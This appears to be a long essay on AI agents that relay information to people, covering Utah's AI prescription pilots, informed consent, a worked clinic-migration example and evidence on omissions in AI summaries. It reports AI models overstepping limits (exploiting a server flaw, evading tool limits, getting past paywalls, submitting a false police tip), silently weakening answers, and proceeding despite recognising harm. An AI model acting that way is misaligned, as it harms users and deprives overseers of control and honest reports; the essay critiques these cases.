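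Knowing the patient is harder. Doctronic's check of pharmacy records can show that another doctor has since changed the dose, which the patient may have forgotten to mention. But a patient who started full-dose apixaban at 79, weighing 62 kg, may since have turned 80 and lost 4 kg. That patient now meets two of the label's three criteria for a lower dose, and the pharmacy's records may show nothing wrong. A doctor might notice that the patient's clothes are loose, but the software would have to ask about weight. None of the eight headings in Doctronic's assessment mentions weight, although a question about it could fall under recent changes in health. Since the software isn't allowed to change the dose, it should send this patient to a doctor.

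Testers can check for such gaps by giving the agent invented patients who will reveal a crucial fact only if asked, and counting how often it asks. Some facts will still go unnoticed because nobody had a reason to look for them. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients in for checks on other health issues. The agreement preserves some of these visits by limiting how many renewals a patient may have without seeing a clinician.

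### Weighing the individual case

The medical board expects a clinical decision on every refill, but doctors may not always make one. Doctronic had already told the state in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical interaction with the patient. An agent can ask every question every time, at any hour, in the patient's own language. The Utah Department of Commerce's web page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports anecdotes of more thorough history-taking, but after about three months the state still had no robust evidence of benefits.

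Winston & Strawn go further and suggest that if the doctrine rests on doctors knowing more about drugs than patients do, the same rationale could apply to AI acting on its own. They could well be right about knowledge. In some fields an agent may already know more than the doctor a patient would otherwise see, and it certainly has more time. But superior knowledge is only one of the reasons courts give for trusting doctors. It is also fair to compare an agent with a rushed doctor when deciding whether it improves on what patients now get, but being rushed doesn't excuse a doctor who fails to disclose a material risk.

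An agent can ask about a patient's circumstances without using the answers in its decision. It might record failing kidneys and approve the drug regardless. Testers can check for this by changing one fact at a time. If two patients differ only in kidney function, and the drug is safe for just one of them, the agent should treat them differently. The agent should also recognise when it must stop. Fixed rules for stopping are cruder than judgment but easier to test. In a separate pilot for psychiatric refills, for example, the Utah Department of Commerce requires the software to send patients to a clinician if it detects suicidality, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if they ask for a human.

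Both pilots measure how often the software's decisions match doctors' decisions, but this rate can mislead. Suppose doctors would approve 95 of every 100 renewal requests. Software that approved all 100 would match them 95 percent of the time while wrongly approving the other five. Regulators therefore need separate match rates for difficult cases and for refusals. One strength of Doctronic's agreement is that it requires separate figures for accepted and denied requests.

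The early stages are also too small to rule out uncommon harms. If a harm affects one patient in 100, there is about a 37 percent chance that none of the first 100 patients will suffer it. The chance is about the same for a one-in-500 harm among 500 patients. That chance of missing a harm is tolerable for acne creams, which rarely injure anyone seriously, but much less so for blood thinners.

### Who answers for the agent

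Software can't lose a licence, a reputation or a lawsuit, as a doctor who neglects patients can, so a person or company has to bear the consequences instead. The Doctronic agreement leaves injured patients' legal remedies intact, but the state's licensing division also promises not to discipline a provider who is only the named prescriber on a renewal and never deals with the patient. A patient who sees a doctor's name on the prescription could reasonably assume the doctor had considered the case.

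The two pilots differ over what the companies may put in their terms. Stanford Law School reported in March 2026 that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for the system. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Nolla* (2026) forbids terms that limit the company's liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. This is a considerable improvement that other regulators could easily copy.

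Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, but it is less certain whether a patient could win a claim. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not worked out who is responsible, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet." Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review.

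Most of the evidence on this condition comes from documents, including the terms of service, the insurance policy, and a record of who can suspend the agent and whether they have. An independent log matters too, because nobody can hold a company responsible for an omission that left no trace. Ruth should ask whether the company behind her phone agent would repay her if it missed the price-rise clause. If its terms say that she uses the agent at her own risk, she has no good reason to trust it with a two-year contract.

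### Whether the warning gets through

The Utah agreements focus on whether the software makes the right decision. Before a renewal, Doctronic must tell patients who it is, that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data, and where to complain. The benchmarks in its agreement include approval rates, agreement with physicians, requests for human review, speed and patient satisfaction. Neither the required disclosures nor the benchmarks include telling patients about a drug's risks.

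The omission is partly understandable, because somebody should have explained those risks when the patient first got the drug. But many patients will not have heard them or will have forgotten. Doctronic's list includes hydroxychloroquine, a close relative of the chloroquine in the *Sterling* litigation, which can also damage the eyes. The software has to ask about new side effects, and a patient might then report blurred vision, but the software does not tell the patient that continuing the drug could cause it.

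For a first prescription, the gap would be more serious. According to ABC News, Nolla's patients give informed consent before they fill in the questionnaire and scan their faces, and the system produces a treatment plan only after that. Consent at that point can cover the use of AI and of the patient's photographs, but it can hardly cover the risks of a cream the system has not yet chosen. If the app explains the cream and asks for consent again before the patient accepts it, the order does no harm.

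Under *Himes*, it matters whether the doctor would have passed the warning on, and courts have to reconstruct that from testimony years later. When an agent talks to the patient, there may be a transcript. An auditor can list the material facts on the label, read a sample of conversations, and count how many of those facts the agent told the patient. The sample should include patients who were impatient or plainly wanted the drug, since language models tend to go along with what users want. This condition may therefore be easier to verify for software than for doctors, provided the company keeps the record and lets outsiders see it.

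### Is it a vaccination clinic?

At its last stage, a successful prescribing agent could approve thousands of requests a day, most of which no doctor would see. It would resemble the clinics in *Davis*, which gave the vaccine to anyone who came, only if it failed to weigh individual cases. The court objected that nobody had considered the individual, and the number of patients did not matter by itself. An agent that asks about a patient's allergies and refuses the drug because of them has considered the individual, which the West Yellowstone clinic never did.

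It would also hold for some agents outside medicine. Suppose the company behind Ruth's agent decides that two-year contracts are generally good value, and the agent then accepts them for 100,000 customers. The company may be right on average, as the medical society was about the vaccine, but it has not decided whether a two-year contract is right for Ruth, who wants to be free to leave in the autumn.

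Software is riskier than a clinic or a profession in one respect, because copies of one program are likely to make the same mistake everywhere, while different doctors make different mistakes. Sampling may be slow to reveal the mistake. If software handles 10,000 renewals a month and wrongly approves one in 1,000, a random 5 percent sample has only about a 40 percent chance of including any of that month's ten errors. A 10 percent sample raises the chance to about 65 percent, and the reviewer still has to recognise the error. Once someone finds it, though, the company can correct every copy at once, which a medical board cannot do with its doctors.

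The case for a direct warning is also stronger than it was in 1963. Wyeth could say that it never met the people queuing for its vaccine, but an agent is already talking with the patient and can give a warning in a few sentences. Officials also had a reason to fear that warnings would put people off, because a vaccine protects the community as well as the person who takes it. That reason doesn't apply to an acne cream, since nobody else's health depends on whether the patient uses it.

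### Is it drug advertising?

In *Perez*, the New Jersey court thought a company that marketed directly to patients could not insist on warning only their doctors. Nolla also markets directly to patients, promising "effective acne treatment from $4.99 a month" with "no office visit" in an announcement quoted by ABC News. Wyeth's advertisements for Norplant allegedly also appealed to convenience.

Unlike Wyeth, which was advertising a drug, Nolla is mainly advertising an intermediary. A patient choosing an intermediary needs to know different things, such as how often it is wrong, when a human checks it, and what its owner gains from a prescription. A Nolla press release describes custom compounded medicines that go directly to patients' homes. A company that both recommends and supplies a treatment has a financial reason to recommend it, which a doctor who only writes the prescription ordinarily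 lacks. Nolla's Utah agreement requires it to label advertisements for specific products and disclose any arrangement with a third party to promote them, but the disclosure rule does not clearly cover a company's interest in its own products.

An agent may also be more persuasive than a magazine. Etkin and Joralemon note that what it says answers the user's own question and so looks like personal medical advice. They cite an experiment in which lay people could not reliably tell inaccurate AI answers from doctors' answers, and trusted both about equally. In *Perez*, a doctor could at least correct a false impression before implanting the capsules. If the software that attracts the patient also writes the prescription, nobody else is there to do so.

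The legal parallel is weaker than the practical one. Few courts have followed *Perez*. A patient suing over an agent would need to show that its advice misled them before they decided, which Patricia Hamilton could not do because she saw the video too late. AI developers would have trouble using the *Perez* defence for companies that follow federal rules. Bressman wrote in April 2026 that the Food and Drug Administration had not authorised any generative AI model or commented publicly on the Utah pilot.

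### When one agent informs another

Sometimes an agent gets its information from another agent. Doctronic proposed a system of several agents, with another language model reviewing every patient interaction. A phone company's sales agent might describe a contract to Ruth's agent, which passes the description to a budgeting agent, which tells Ruth she will save £4 a month.

Each agent in such a chain can lose a fact. If each of three agents passes on a particular warning 95 percent of the time, and their failures are independent, the warning reaches the person about 86 percent of the time. With five agents, the figure falls to 77 percent. The failures may not be independent, because two agents built on the same model may overlook the same clause. Using one to review the other's work therefore adds less protection than it seems to.

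Agents can also fail to pass on a warning in the way Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye feared sellers would in *Webb*, where each could assume that the next already knew. Ruth's agent may leave out the price rise because the budgeting agent has access to the contract, while the budgeting agent treats it as something she has already been told. *Webb* suggests that whoever relies on the next agent to give a warning should have good reason to expect that it will. One company should be responsible for the whole chain, and should test it by planting a material fact at the start and checking whether it reaches the person at the end.

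A human in the chain helps only if that person has a specific job. Doctronic must label its prescription renewals so that pharmacists know they come from AI, and a pharmacist can refer any renewal to a doctor. But in some states pharmacists generally have no duty to warn customers about side effects, so the developer should not assume that they will.

Patients can also carry information from one AI to another. Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults in which 21.5 percent had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users had changed their medicines because of it. Someone might stop taking a drug on a chatbot's advice and later ask a different agent to renew the prescription. Etkin and Joralemon want doctors to ask patients whether they have used a chatbot for advice about medicines or symptoms, and a prescribing agent should ask too.

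### A rule about liability

The main objection to this approach is that the learned intermediary doctrine was never a theory of valid consent. Etkin and Joralemon describe it as a rule that allocates the duty to warn, while malpractice and informed consent law enforce what the clinician owes the patient. Whether a developer is liable therefore does not show whether anyone consented.

The objection is correct, and it rules out some tempting arguments. Xu proposes that liability should rise with a system's independence from human review. That may be a reasonable way to divide the cost of injuries, but it does little to help us judge consent, because an agent might explain every risk clearly without human review or explain none under close supervision.

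The reasoning courts used to justify the doctrine still applies. They had to ask when one person may sensibly depend on another for information about a danger, and that question remains regardless of who pays for the injury. Ruth depends on her agent to notice a clause that would change her mind. If the agent never saw the clause, knew nothing about her plans or tended to leave out such clauses, her silence doesn't show that she accepted it.

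Of these conditions, passing the information on is the most closely tied to consent, because people cannot take a material fact into account if they never hear it from any source. Accountability is less closely tied, since a patient who hears and understands every important risk from an agent can give informed consent even if the agent's maker has disclaimed all liability. She would be taking a worse bargain, though, and she should hear about the disclaimer before she consents.

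## Deciding what to relay, what to summarise and when to escalate

Even an agent that is fit to act as an intermediary cannot pass on everything it reads, so it needs a way to sort the facts. An invented example shows how this might work.

Nadia owns a small physiotherapy clinic that takes about 1,700 bookings a month. She tells her AI agent to move the clinic's appointment records to a new booking service, close the account with the old one, and spend no more than £150 a month. The agent reads both companies' terms and exports the records to the clinic's own computer. It finds eight facts that might matter to her:

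1. The new service charges £120 a month for up to 1,500 bookings, and 40p for each booking after that.
2. The contract lasts twelve months and renews for another twelve unless the clinic gives 60 days' written notice.
3. The new service may use booking data, including the reason for each visit, to develop its products. Opting out costs £25 a month.
4. The old service erases all records 30 days after an account closes and cannot restore them.
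5. The old service shows 18,000 appointments, but the exported file contains only 17,640. The agent does not know why.
6. The company that makes the agent earns £90 for each customer it brings to the new service.
7. The new service texts patients a reminder 24 hours before an appointment. The old one did so 48 hours before. The clinic can change the setting.
8. Online booking will be unavailable from 1 a.m. to 3 a.m. on the Sunday of the switch.

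If the agent forwards both sets of terms, Nadia will probably not read them, and she would not learn about the missing appointments from them anyway. If it reports only "Your new booking service is ready," she will not learn about the terms or the missing appointments.

### How to tell her, and whether to wait

The agent has to decide how to tell Nadia about each fact and, separately, whether it may carry on before she answers. Relaying and summarising are ways of telling her, while escalating means stopping until she or another responsible person decides. The same fact can therefore call for both. The procedure has four steps:

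1. Relay the original words or figures if they bind the principal, warn of a danger, or set a price or a dose.
2. Summarise anything else that bears on the decision, if a shorter wording would serve the principal as well.
3. Leave the rest out of the message, but keep it where the principal can find it.
4. Before each action, check whether it is irreversible, falls outside the mandate, turns on the principal's values, involves a conflict of interest, or rests on facts the agent is unsure of. If so, escalate.

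The original words matter most where a small change has a large effect. "You can cancel with two months' notice" summarises the second fact but omits that the notice must be in writing. A clinic that relied on it and telephoned instead could owe another year's fees. A patient who reads "10 mg a day" instead of "one 5 mg tablet in the morning and one in the evening" might take both tablets at once. Changing "cannot restore them" to "may be difficult to recover" weakens a warning.

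When relaying a clause, the agent should quote only the sentence that states the relevant term, and often add a sentence of its own. Nadia could read the tariff and still think she will pay £120, because few people know offhand how many bookings their clinic takes. The agent does know, so it should add that 200 extra bookings at 40p each bring the monthly bill to £200. It should keep this calculation separate from the quotation so that she can see which figures bind the company and which are an estimate.

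The reminder setting doesn't need the same care. The agent can tell Nadia, "Patients will get their reminder one day ahead instead of two, unless you change it," and she will have the information she needs.

### Five reasons to stop

An agent should stop before an irreversible act even if the principal has asked for it. Nadia told the agent to close the old account, but she may not have known that closing it would erase the records. The agent can keep working while it waits, provided it leaves the irreversible steps until last. It can export the records, for example, because a failed export leaves the originals untouched.

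Some acts are harder to undo than they look. The agent could upload the patients' records to the new service and delete them the next day, but the company might already have used them to develop a product. The agent should ask about the third fact before it uploads anything.

The fee falls outside the mandate because Nadia set a limit of £150 and the bill will probably be £200. The agent may have good reason to think she would agree to pay more, perhaps because every rival charges £220. That is a reason to recommend the service to her, but it doesn't entitle the agent to treat her limit as approximate.

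Whether to allow the reuse of patient data is a question of values. The agent can work out that opting out costs £300 a year, but it can't determine, by calculation or further research, how much Nadia should mind a software company learning why a named patient came to the clinic. Her patients also have a stake in the answer, and data protection law may require more than her approval, so the agent shouldn't guess her answer from her past choices.

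The commission is a conflict of interest. Under the American rules of agency described earlier, a human agent would have to disclose the £90 and get Nadia's consent. It makes no difference that the agent would have picked the same service without the commission, because Nadia wouldn't know to check that unless someone told her about the commission.

The missing appointments are the hardest case, because an agent is slightly unsure of almost everything and would never finish if it stopped for every doubt. It should first make any quick check that might settle the matter, such as comparing the two lists to see whether all 360 missing entries are cancelled appointments. If a doubt remains, the agent should stop only if being wrong would change what it ought to do next. That is true of the missing entries, because the next step is to close the only account that still holds them.

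The agent also has to put the question to someone who can answer it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of thirty experts whose topics included what makes human oversight effective. The person in charge needs the power to intervene, enough access to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure to follow. Nadia's receptionist can see the agent's message and click "yes," but has no authority to let a company reuse patients' data. If Nadia is on holiday and nobody else has that authority, the agent should leave the old account open. The clinic pays for another month of the old service, a minor expense compared with losing the records.

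### What a fact is worth to the principal

Many facts do not clearly belong in the message or out of it. The agent can decide about these by comparing what a fact might save Nadia with what it costs her to read it. It should tell her when

q × L > c

where q is the chance that the fact changes her decision, L is the loss she avoids if it does, and c is the cost of her attention.

The rule comes from comparing the outcomes if the agent speaks and if it stays silent. If it stays silent, Nadia goes ahead as planned. If it tells her, she either changes course and saves L, with probability q, or goes ahead and saves nothing. Either way, she spends c on reading the message. Telling her is therefore worth qL − c on average, which is positive when qL is greater than c. Decision theorists call qL the expected value of the information.

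Suppose Nadia values her time at £60 an hour, or £1 a minute. An extra line in a message she was going to read anyway takes her half a minute, so c is 50p. An interruption takes her about five minutes, which is worth £5.

The agent thinks there is a 5 percent chance that Nadia would change the reminder setting. If she did, the clinic would fill one more cancelled slot, worth £50. The fact is worth 0.05 × £50 = £2.50, so the agent should give it a line in the message but not interrupt her. For the two hours without online booking, the agent puts q at 1 percent and L at £20, so the fact is worth 20p and can stay in the log. The fee is £600 a year above her limit, and there is an even chance that she would look elsewhere if she knew, so telling her is worth about £300.

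The rule goes wrong if the agent applies it to one fact at a time. The missing appointments do no harm while the old account stays open, and closing the account does no harm if the export is complete. An agent that considered each fact separately, assuming everything else was in order, could conclude that neither was worth mentioning. Together they mean the clinic will permanently lose 360 appointment records. The agent therefore has to consider what a set of facts would change, which is harder because eight facts can combine in 255 ways. In practice, it can look for facts that bear on the same action, as both of these bear on closing the account.

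Timing also matters. Once the old service has erased the records, no fact about them can change Nadia's decision to close the account, so q is zero. A full and honest report the next day would be useful for other purposes, but it could not contribute to her consent.

### Facts the agent tells every time

The rule is a sensible way to choose between minor facts. The agent should not use it for every decision, because the agent estimates q itself and because consent protects a person's right to decide as well as their welfare.

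The £90 commission shows how much the rule depends on the estimate of q, the chance that a fact would change Nadia's mind. The agent has compared six booking services and found this one the cheapest for the clinic, so it puts q at 1 percent for the commission. If she did go elsewhere, it expects her to save £40 by finding a deal it had missed. Telling her is therefore worth 40p, less than the 50p it costs her to read the fact, and under the rule the agent would say nothing. If q were 2 percent, the fact would be worth 80p and the agent would have to tell her. Nobody can reliably tell 1 percent from 2 percent for a decision that Nadia will make once, and the agent's maker gains if the estimate is low.

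An agent may underestimate q even if nobody gains from the error. A fact with a high q would probably make the principal change the plan, and an agent trained to complete plans has a reason to discount it. Some evidence suggests that a model can notice a danger and still continue. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in cybersecurity exercises, where it had told its models to attack a target. Researchers edited the transcript of one incident to add clearer signs that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it recognised that it was now more likely to do real damage. Anthropic adds that models sometimes tried to stop the task, never tried to conceal evidence, and are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use. That is fair, because a booking agent's work doesn't involve attacking targets. But an agent that can recognise a risk and proceed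 regardless should not be the only judge of whether to mention it.

Errors in q matter most when L is large. Suppose losing the 360 records would cost the clinic £2,000 if an insurer later asked for them. The agent should then mention the gap whenever q is above 50p ÷ £2,000, which is one in 4,000. No agent can accurately estimate probabilities that small. It is simpler and safer to tell Nadia about every serious loss without doing the calculation.

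A company can make the same mistake by averaging over all its users. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect roughly 0.03 percent of traffic. A notice would almost never matter to a randomly chosen user, but it could matter a great deal to a researcher whose request triggered the restriction, because the obvious response would be to use another model. The restriction applied to work on developing frontier language models, and Fortune (2026) reported a day later that Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing systems. The company therefore had its own interest in the matter. It soon changed the safeguard so that users would see whenever a request went to a weaker model.

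Even a perfect estimate of q would not solve the problem of rights. Suppose the agent knows Nadia well enough to be certain that she will accept the reuse of patient data. Then q is zero, the information is worth nothing under the rule, and the agent never asks. As its predictions improved, it would ask her less, until she was deciding only the matters on which it expected her to disagree with it. The outcomes might be just as good, but the agent would be making the other decisions for her. Judge Wisdom's answer to the paediatricians in the polio vaccine case applies here. Parents had a right to choose the risk, even though nearly all of them would have accepted the vaccine.

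The other difficulty is that L can be negative. Spence kept quiet in *Canterbury* because, in effect, he believed that patients who changed their minds would be worse off. On that view, disclosure had a negative value even before counting anyone's time. The court rejected that reasoning, but an agent that measures L by its own view of what is good for the principal would repeat it. L has to reflect what the principal cares about, and on serious matters the agent should disclose the fact even when it expects the principal to respond unwisely.

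The remedy is a short fixed list of facts that the agent always tells, whatever it calculates. For most tasks the list would include:

- the total the principal will probably pay, and what could raise it;
- what commits them, for how long, and how they can get out;
- any serious or permanent harm that might follow;
- who will receive personal data, and for what purpose;
- anything the agent's maker or operator stands to gain;
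- anything important that the agent could not check or failed to do.

The principal or their organisation should approve the list. The agent may add to it for a particular task but should never remove anything. Nadia herself can ask to hear less. If she doesn't want details of ordinary notice periods, the agent may leave them out, because she has the right to decline the information.

A fixed list can become boilerplate. Each item makes the others more work to read, and an organisation worried about lawsuits will be tempted to add many more. That is a good reason to limit the list to large losses and matters of right, and to leave everything else to the rule.

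Nadia's eight facts then fall out as follows:

| Fact | How Nadia hears about it | Does the agent stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | The tariff in its original words, with the expected bill of £200 | Yes, before signing, because the bill exceeds her limit |
| Renewal and notice | The clause in its original words | No, because the term is familiar for a service of this kind |
| Reuse of patient data | The clause in its original words, with the price of opting out | Yes, before signing or uploading, because the choice turns on her values |
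| Erasure of old records | The warning in its original words | Yes, before closing the old account, because nobody can restore them |
| Missing appointments | Both totals, and what the agent has checked | Yes, before closing the old account, because the agent is unsure of the facts |
| Commission | The amount and who receives it | Yes, before signing, because of the conflict of interest |
| Reminder setting | One line of summary | No |
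| Two hours without online booking | Only in the log | No |

The agent needs to stop and ask about five facts, but it can group them into two stops. It can ask about the fee, the data and the commission before it signs, and about the erasure and the missing appointments before it closes the old account. Grouping matters because people who get too many prompts stop reading them.

### What developers ask of their models

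Nadia's agent will probably run on a model from a large developer, and several developers publish documents describing how their models should behave. These documents partly overlap with the sorting procedure but are much more general.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the Spec's five core values, honesty and transparency, means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. At the clinic, honesty clearly covers the missing appointments,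 and human agency supports asking Nadia about her patients' data.

In the previous version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. It also listed ways to limit the damage from mistakes, including controlling side effects, staying within bounds and expressing uncertainty. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared that version with the updated one and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the earlier guidance is probably still a fair indication of what OpenAI wants.

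A new subsection of the Spec explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Nadia's past messages might show that she guards her patients' privacy closely, which would be a good reason to put the data clause at the top. They might instead show that she has accepted similar terms from three other companies, which an agent could take as permission not to ask. Such context helps to estimate q, but it cannot replace the fixed list. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its examples teach little about difficult cases, because several considerations already settle the answers. The data clause would be a better test than most of the Spec's examples.

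The Spec also covers OpenAI's own conflicts of interest. In explaining its approach, OpenAI describes a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. If OpenAI keeps to this, the model itself should not favour a booking service because of a commission. But the £90 in Nadia's case goes to whoever built the agent on top of the model, so she still needs to hear about it.

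Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes closer to a duty to volunteer information. Claude should share relevant information by default, although other considerations can outweigh this, such as the deploying company's legitimate business reasons. If Claude declines part of a task, it should say so and not pass off a weaker result as its best work. The silent restriction on Fable 5 was hard to reconcile with that. The constitution also says that pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. This is close to the reasoning behind q × L > c, and it means Claude should ask Nadia before closing the old account. The constitution also says it is better for Claude to report that it cannot do a task as specified than to get around a safeguard.

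Microsoft is the most explicit about stopping. In September 2026 it published Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models and asked for public comments. The draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). It ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The 37-page document is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

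| Document | What the model should tell people | When it should ask or stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | What it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about | When an action depends on assumptions about what the user wants |
| Anthropic's constitution | Relevant information by default, and the fact that it is declining | Before destructive actions, or when it can't do the task within the rules |
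| Microsoft's draft code | Its reasoning, which it may not hide | When someone shuts it down, or when finishing would mean working around the rules |

The three companies agree on many points, and an agent that followed any of these documents well would probably raise the missing appointments with Nadia. It is less certain to mention the notice period and the commission, because a model can be truthful and still not volunteer a particular clause. Since the provisions are so general, whoever sets up the agent for the clinic has to write the fixed list. A developer writing for millions of users can't know which facts matter to a physiotherapist.

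### Working around instead of stopping

A published standard is weak evidence of how a model behaves. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) describes four categories of cases in which Claude took actions on real websites and servers that nobody intended. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

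The best-documented case involved the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page had a form for tips about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a false tip. The police system marked it as spam, so it had little effect, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable."

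The assignment permitted Claude to perform tasks on web pages, and on a literal reading a tip form is part of a web page. A check for irreversible acts would have caught the problem, because Claude can't take back a tip once a detective has read it. A check of the mandate would also have caught it, if Claude had considered what the person who set the assignment would have wanted. The other three categories are clearer. A fee, an access token or a limit on a tool is a sign that someone has withheld permission, and an agent that gets past it has widened its own authority.

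"Most cases" does not mean that Claude usually works around restrictions. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. Anthropic was also searching its transcripts for unintended actions, so a run in which Claude met a paywall, stopped and reported it would not have counted as an incident. The report therefore shows that a leading model sometimes does the opposite of what its developer's constitution recommends, but not how often.

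The setting may have encouraged this behaviour. In some of the runs, Anthropic had deliberately given Claude internet access to grade it on real-world tasks. A model under test has an incentive to finish, and an obstacle can look like part of the test. But ordinary customers create a similar incentive when they rate an agent by whether it finished the job.

A workaround could easily look like success to Nadia. Suppose the booking service has a free plan for very small practices. An agent facing a £200 bill and a £150 limit might register her clinic as two smaller ones and report that it had moved the records at no charge. It would have stayed within her budget but broken the service's terms in her name, and she would find out only if the company closed both accounts. Because the message would be accurate about the price but omit the breach, an agent should also report any restriction it met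 and what it did about it.

Besides improving its instructions, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. According to Rijo, the tools blocked every case in the report. That is encouraging, though cases already studied are easier to block than new ones.

A clinic can take the same approach on a smaller scale. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, in a companion to the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities. The first is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Nadia's agent needs to read and export the old records but doesn't need to close the account, so she can give it a login that doesn't allow closure. She can also give it a payment card that declines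 any charge above £150. If the agent misjudges q or finds a reason not to ask, the old service will refuse to close the account, and the records will still be there when Nadia looks into the missing 360.

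## Writing and checking the summary

Once an agent has worked out which facts a person needs, it has to condense most of them. Suppose Tomas has back pain, and a surgeon recommends a laminectomy in a two-page letter. The surgeon writes that about 70 in 100 patients get relief and about 1 in 100 ends up paralysed. She also mentions a small study suggesting that physiotherapy may work as well for people whose pain began recently. Tomas asks his agent for a short version, and it writes, "Most patients get relief from this operation. Physiotherapy is another option." Tomas could check both sentences against the letter, find nothing false, and still go into surgery without knowing about the risk of paralysis.

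### Facts that go missing

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs observe in *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) that a summary can lack a decision, qualification, quantity or condition essential to its meaning even when the source supports every statement in it. Because an omission leaves nothing on the page to check, readers can notice it only by going back to the source, which they wanted to avoid.

Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where clinicians already use language models to summarise records. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments, mainly positive, on AI summaries of patients' charts. But *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations, which are statements with no basis in the record. In one hallucination, the software described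 a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the notes had called it "moderate".

Lin and colleagues looked for omissions in summaries that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote of 25 hospital stays. Their software picked out the ten most likely omissions in each summary, and two clinicians reviewed them. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten as clinically meaningful. Requiring only one clinician's confirmation is a lenient standard, but the summaries may also have had omissions beyond the ten reviewed.

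Published error rates vary widely with what researchers count. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports that 47 percent of GPT-4's summaries left out something clinically relevant, in a study of 100 visits that used models that are now old. *Novelty to necessity* cites an omission rate of 3.45 percent across 450 consultations. These figures may be closer than they look, because if each fact had a 3.45 percent chance of being omitted, independently of the others, about half of all summaries of twenty facts would lack at least one.

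The emergency study also found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, but a patient's consent can still depend on one unusual error.

Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had three models write 1,800 summaries of clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. The most common failure was unsupported claims, rather than omissions. A checker therefore has to look for claims the source doesn't support as well as for missing information.

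### Claims that become too strong

An agent can also report a fact without its limits. Tomas's surgeon qualified the claim about physiotherapy in three ways: the study was small, physiotherapy "may" work as well as surgery, and the finding was about recent pain. A summary that says "Physiotherapy works as well as surgery" leaves out all three qualifications.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models change the certainty of a claim. They gave five models about 1,200 sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and asked for paraphrases, newspaper versions or plain versions for patients. Another model judged whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original. In a test with 129 people, this model's judgments matched the group's average opinion better than a typical individual's did.

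Depending on the model and the task, 12.5 to 75 percent of the rewritten sentences were more or less certain than the originals. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one example, a radiologist had listed chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone, and a model's paraphrase gave it as the cause. Newspaper versions were the least faithful, and versions for patients changed certainty in 12.5 to 27 percent of cases.

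When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased the medical sentences, it had raised the certainty of 20 percent of them after the first rewrite and 40 percent after the fifth. This matters when one agent summarises another agent's summary.

Models also extend findings to people who were not studied. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. One trial had found that dulaglutide, at either of two once-weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. One model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients and left out the dose and the 26 weeks. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened conclusions in 26 to 73 percent of cases, while summaries by Claude models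 did not differ significantly from the originals in this respect. For 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by human experts.

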